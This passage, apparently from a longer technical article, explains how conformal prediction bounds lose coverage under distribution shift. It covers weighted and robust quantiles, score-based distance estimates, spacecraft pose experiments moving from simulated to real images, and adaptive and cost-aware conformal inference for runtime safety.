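If the runs are independent and run i differs from the new run by a distance of δ, then Dᵢ is at most 2δ − δ². With δ = 0.03 for every run, the loss is at most 5.9 points, so the guarantee is only about 89%. The 92% figure is therefore better when all the calibration runs come from a single distribution.

The general result is more useful when conditions drift, for example as a lens gets dirty over several months. The engineers can then give older runs less weight, perhaps multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. In data on electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to the target. Weighting again shrinks the effective calibration set. If the factor is 0.95 or less, a 95% bound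 is infinite no matter how many old runs the engineers have, because the total weight of those runs never reaches the 19 needed for a finite bound.

If the likelihood ratio is instead limited to 2, no set of runs becomes more than twice as likely, including the runs that exceed the bound. The limit on the failure probability therefore rises from 5% to 10%. The fog example reaches this limit.

The ratio multiplies the failure probability, while the total variation distance adds to it, which matters when failures are rare. If the original error level is 0.1%, a ratio of at most 2 raises it to at most 0.2%, but a distance of 0.03 can raise it to 3.1%. However, if a condition that never occurred in calibration appears in 3% of new runs, the ratio is infinite even though the distance may be only 0.03.

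### Robust quantiles

Engineers can calibrate at a stricter level to offset the loss of coverage. To keep 95% coverage when the new distribution is within a distance of 0.03 of the calibration distribution, they need a 98% bound, which requires at least 49 runs instead of 19. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) generalises this to a family of measures called f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is the average of f(w) over the calibration distribution, where w is the likelihood ratio of the new distribution to the calibration distribution. The guarantee covers every new distribution in a "ball" of radius ε, meaning those whose divergence from the calibration distribution is at most ε.

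Suppose a bound has coverage β in calibration. As Lindemann and colleagues set out the method, its worst coverage anywhere in the ball is the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which

β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

The engineers choose β so that this worst case equals their target, then add a small correction for the number of calibration runs. With f(t) = |t − 1|/2, the divergence is the total variation distance and the worst case is β − ε, as before. With f(t) = t·ln t, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a 95% target requires a calibration level of 97.5% for a radius of 0.01 and about 99.7% for a radius of 0.1.

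The table compares the methods for the rise in fog from 10% to 20%, with a 95% target and many calibration runs.

| What the engineers know | Calibration level | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they make no correction | 95% | 3 m (covers only 90%) |
| How common fog is in use | 95%, reweighted | 4 m |
| Likelihood ratio is at most 2 | 97.5% | 4 m |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.044 | 99.1% | 4.6 m |
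| Total variation distance is at most 0.1 | 105%, which is impossible | Infinite |

The bound in the last row is infinite because, at a distance of 0.1, 10% of new runs could have errors of any size. The bound has to cover the worst change of a given size, even if the actual change is fairly harmless. Large shifts can therefore leave the engineers with no usable bound, as Lindemann and colleagues also warn.

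### Estimating the change for images

A theorem can assume a distance of 0.03, but engineers need a reason to believe that figure. Measuring the distance between two sets of images is unlikely to provide one. If every real photograph contains a trace of sensor noise that no simulated image has, the total variation distance between the real and simulated images is 1, the maximum, even if the noise never affects the detector.

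The relevant distance is the one between the scores, which can't be larger than the distance between the images and may be much smaller. Barber and colleagues also prove their bound for the scores, and point out that under this version a drift in features the predictor ignores does little harm. But calculating a score requires the true value, so the engineers need labelled runs from the new environment.

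Knowing the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* between the calibration scores and the scores in the new environment would also be enough to bound the loss of coverage. This distance is the largest difference, over all limits, between the shares of the two groups of scores that fall below the same limit. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives the bounds and gives an example where they allow an interval with 90% coverage, while bounds based on total variation guarantee nothing.

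Unlike the total variation distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easy to estimate from samples, but the estimate needs a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that no share has fallen by more than 0.03, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality requires about 1,700 labelled runs from the new environment, even if the calibration distribution is known exactly and the samples show no difference. The engineers could instead ignore the old data and calibrate a new 95% bound with 95% confidence from only 59 such runs. Measuring the distance makes sense only if the result will apply to several bounds or environments.

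For classifiers, Correia and Louizos need no labels from the new environment. A classifier's output determines the score of every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the smallest and the largest of these. These two extremes give limits on the new distribution of scores, from which they calculate a bound on the *total coverage gap*, the loss or gain in coverage averaged over all error levels from 0 to 1. They then choose weights for the calibration examples that minimize this bound. They test the method on images with artificial corruptions such as fog and on wildlife camera photographs.

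For a safety detector with two labels, however, the limits may be far apart. If the detector gives a picture a 1% probability of being unsafe, the true label's score is either 0.01 or 0.99, and engineers need to tell those two cases apart. Correia and Louizos concede that bounds of this kind can be loose. They also propose closer limits, which usually held in their experiments but aren't guaranteed. A small average loss over all error levels doesn't ensure a small loss at the 5% level.

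Cauchois and colleagues estimate how much shift to expect and make their prediction sets account for it. They tested this on newly collected versions of standard image datasets. The approach is reasonable when future changes resemble past ones. It would fail in the hall with smaller bricks if all the earlier halls had bricks of the same size.

### Spacecraft in simulation and in the laboratory

Two experiments in 2026 measured how far coverage falls when engineers calibrate on simulated images. Both used SPEED+, a dataset for estimating a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image. A second spacecraft needs this estimate to approach the first. The dataset contains computer-generated images and laboratory photographs of a mock-up lit by either diffuse light from lightboxes or direct light from a sunlamp.

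*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) used 1,000 new synthetic images for calibration. Coverage was close to the target on other synthetic images. The table shows how 90% bounds performed on the real photographs over three training runs of a network trained without image augmentation.

| | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the orientation | 21–27% | 9–13% |
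| Coverage of the position | 33–35% | 14–18% |

Coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the score distributions. For orientation under the sunlamp, that distance must therefore have been at least about 0.77, so a correction based on 0.03 would have made no practical difference. To restore 90% coverage, the bound on the orientation error would have had to grow from about 0.5 to 2.8 radians (29° to 160°). Such a bound would be valid but nearly useless, because it includes roughly 78% of all possible orientations.

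The failures also depended on distance. Under the sunlamp, the position bound covered 58.4% of the nearest fifth of the images and 0.1% of the farthest fifth.

Recalculating some of the network's internal averages on unlabelled real images reduced the errors, but orientation coverage rose only to 11–20% under the sunlamp and 24–40% with the lightbox. A network trained on more varied images might have done better from the start. Still, the calibration results did not reveal the problem, because the procedure worked as intended on the synthetic images.

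*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) also found that the guarantee did not carry over to real images. To fix this, the paper changes the calibration images instead of the network. A second model, trained on unlabelled real images, makes the synthetic images look like photographs. The true position and orientation are still known from the simulator, so engineers can calibrate on the altered images as usual.

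This restored coverage for targets of 90% or lower. Actual coverage varied little with the target, so the bounds were much wider than necessary for the lower targets. The remaining loss of coverage depends on the distance between the scores on altered and real images, which, according to the paper, can't be measured without labelled real images. The result is therefore good evidence about this dataset, whose "real" images come from a laboratory rather than from orbit, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for another spacecraft or other lighting.

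Simulation can also supplement real measurements. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) uses simulators to tighten statistical limits on a real robot's average performance, such as how accurately a Unitree G1 humanoid follows commands. Its limits were the tightest in nearly all the comparisons, but they apply to an average, and the cart's proof needs a limit on the largest error in a run.

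### Adjusting the bound during operation

All these methods need some knowledge of the new environment in advance. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, learns from its own misses instead. It starts with the target error level α and updates the level in use, αₜ, after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the true value was outside the bound at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a positive step size. The next bound is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of the past scores, or infinite if αₜ₊₁ is zero or less. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and widens the bound, while a success raises the level by 0.0005.

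The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

number of misses = αT + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T.

An infinite bound can't miss, so the level never falls below −γ, and a similar argument keeps it below 1 + γ. The last term therefore stays bounded as T grows, and the share of misses approaches α. The proof requires no assumption about the data, so it covers fog, smaller bricks and changes nobody anticipated.

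A long-run average is a weak guarantee for safety. With the values above, the formula allows up to six misses in a 20-step run, and they may all come in a row. Three are enough to take the cart from 10 m to 4 m. A larger step size makes the bound react faster, but with γ = 0.05, two consecutive misses at the start make the bound infinite for the next 19 steps, and a cautious cart has to stand still for all of them.

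Misses can also keep occurring at the most dangerous steps indefinitely. Suppose the cart works in a large hall and comes close to a wall at one step in 20, and the bound fails at exactly those steps. The miss rate is then 5%, which is the target. Nineteen successes raise the level by as much as one miss lowers it, so the rule makes no lasting correction.

The rule also needs the true distance to the wall to determine eₜ, and a cart in service does not have this distance. If the cart had a sensor that measured it reliably, it could use that sensor instead of the detector.

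### Counting the severity of a miss

The standard update treats a near miss and a crash alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, respond by replacing eₜ with

Lₜ = eₜ(1 + βcₜ),

where cₜ is the cost of a safety violation, between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the cost counts. If no violation occurs, cₜ is zero and the update is the standard one. With α = 5%, γ = 0.01 and β = 10, a miss that causes a violation of cost 0.5 lowers the level by 0.0595 instead of 0.0095. Starting from 5%, that single miss is enough to make the controller use the largest possible margin.

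The margin covers errors in a learned prediction of the next state's safety. The controller chooses only commands whose predicted safety exceeds the margin, so a violation can happen only when the prediction error is larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most α, and that the average cost per step is at most α/β. They assume that some command, such as emergency braking, always has enough predicted safety.

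They tested the method on four simulated control tasks in which improving task performance tends to push the system out of its safe set. Each simulation lasted 10,000 steps. The table shows their results for a version of the mountain car task.

| Target α | Standard: steps with a violation | Standard: average cost | Cost-aware: steps with a violation | Cost-aware: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
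| 50% | 23.37% | 0.0208 | 4.85% | 0.0041 |
| 10% | 5.98% | 0.0038 | 1.53% | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.0002 | 0.30% | 0.0001 |

At every target, the cost-aware method had fewer and less costly violations. But it is more cautious at the same α, so part of the gain may come from caution alone. With a 1% target, the standard method had fewer violations, a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than the cost-aware method with a 10% target. An engineer could apparently get much of the benefit by using the standard method with a smaller α.

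The new rule penalises misses that coincide with danger, so it would respond to a cart that fails at every wall. But it responds only after a violation, and detecting one requires the exact state after every step. None of the four tasks involved estimating the state from a camera.
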